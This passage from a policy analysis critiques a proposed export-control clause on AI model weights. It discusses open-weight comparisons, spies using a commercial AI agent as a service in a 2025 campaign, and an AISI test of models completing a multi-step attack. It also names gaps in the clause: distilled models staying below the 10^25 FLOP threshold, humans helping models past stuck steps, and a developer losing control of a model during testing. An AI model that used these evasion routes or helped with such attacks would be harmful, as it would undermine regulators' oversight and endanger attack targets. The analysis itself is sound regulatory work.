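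The clause follows the first approach but counts only models that people can download, because a government can order a company to switch off a service but cannot recall downloaded weights. Anthropic argued in June 2026 that other models on the market could do the same as its own. Under this clause, that defence would fail unless one of those models had published weights. However, the entry would cover less whenever a better open model appeared, so a single model published from a country outside the group could free most of the covered models from control.

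### What the clause misses

The clause controls weights, but the spies in the 2025 campaign used a commercial agent as a service and never had any weights. Covering services too would mean deciding who may use a model and for what, which brings back all the problems of a purpose rule.

The clause also tests models working alone. In its report on Zero Energy, AISI said it had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker. The entry would not cover a model that always gets stuck at step 17, although a moderately skilled person might get it past that step and finish the attack. De Mooy notes that dangerous capabilities increasingly come from several models working together, but the clause would test each model separately.

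A small model trained on a larger one's outputs could stay below 10^25 FLOP, so its developer would not have to submit it for laboratory testing. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but it would also send many harmless ones for testing.

The reference attack has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the entry may cover models whose attacks a competent security team would stop within minutes. A developer could also comply with the clause and still lose control of a covered model while testing it, because an export control applies only when the weights leave the company or the country.
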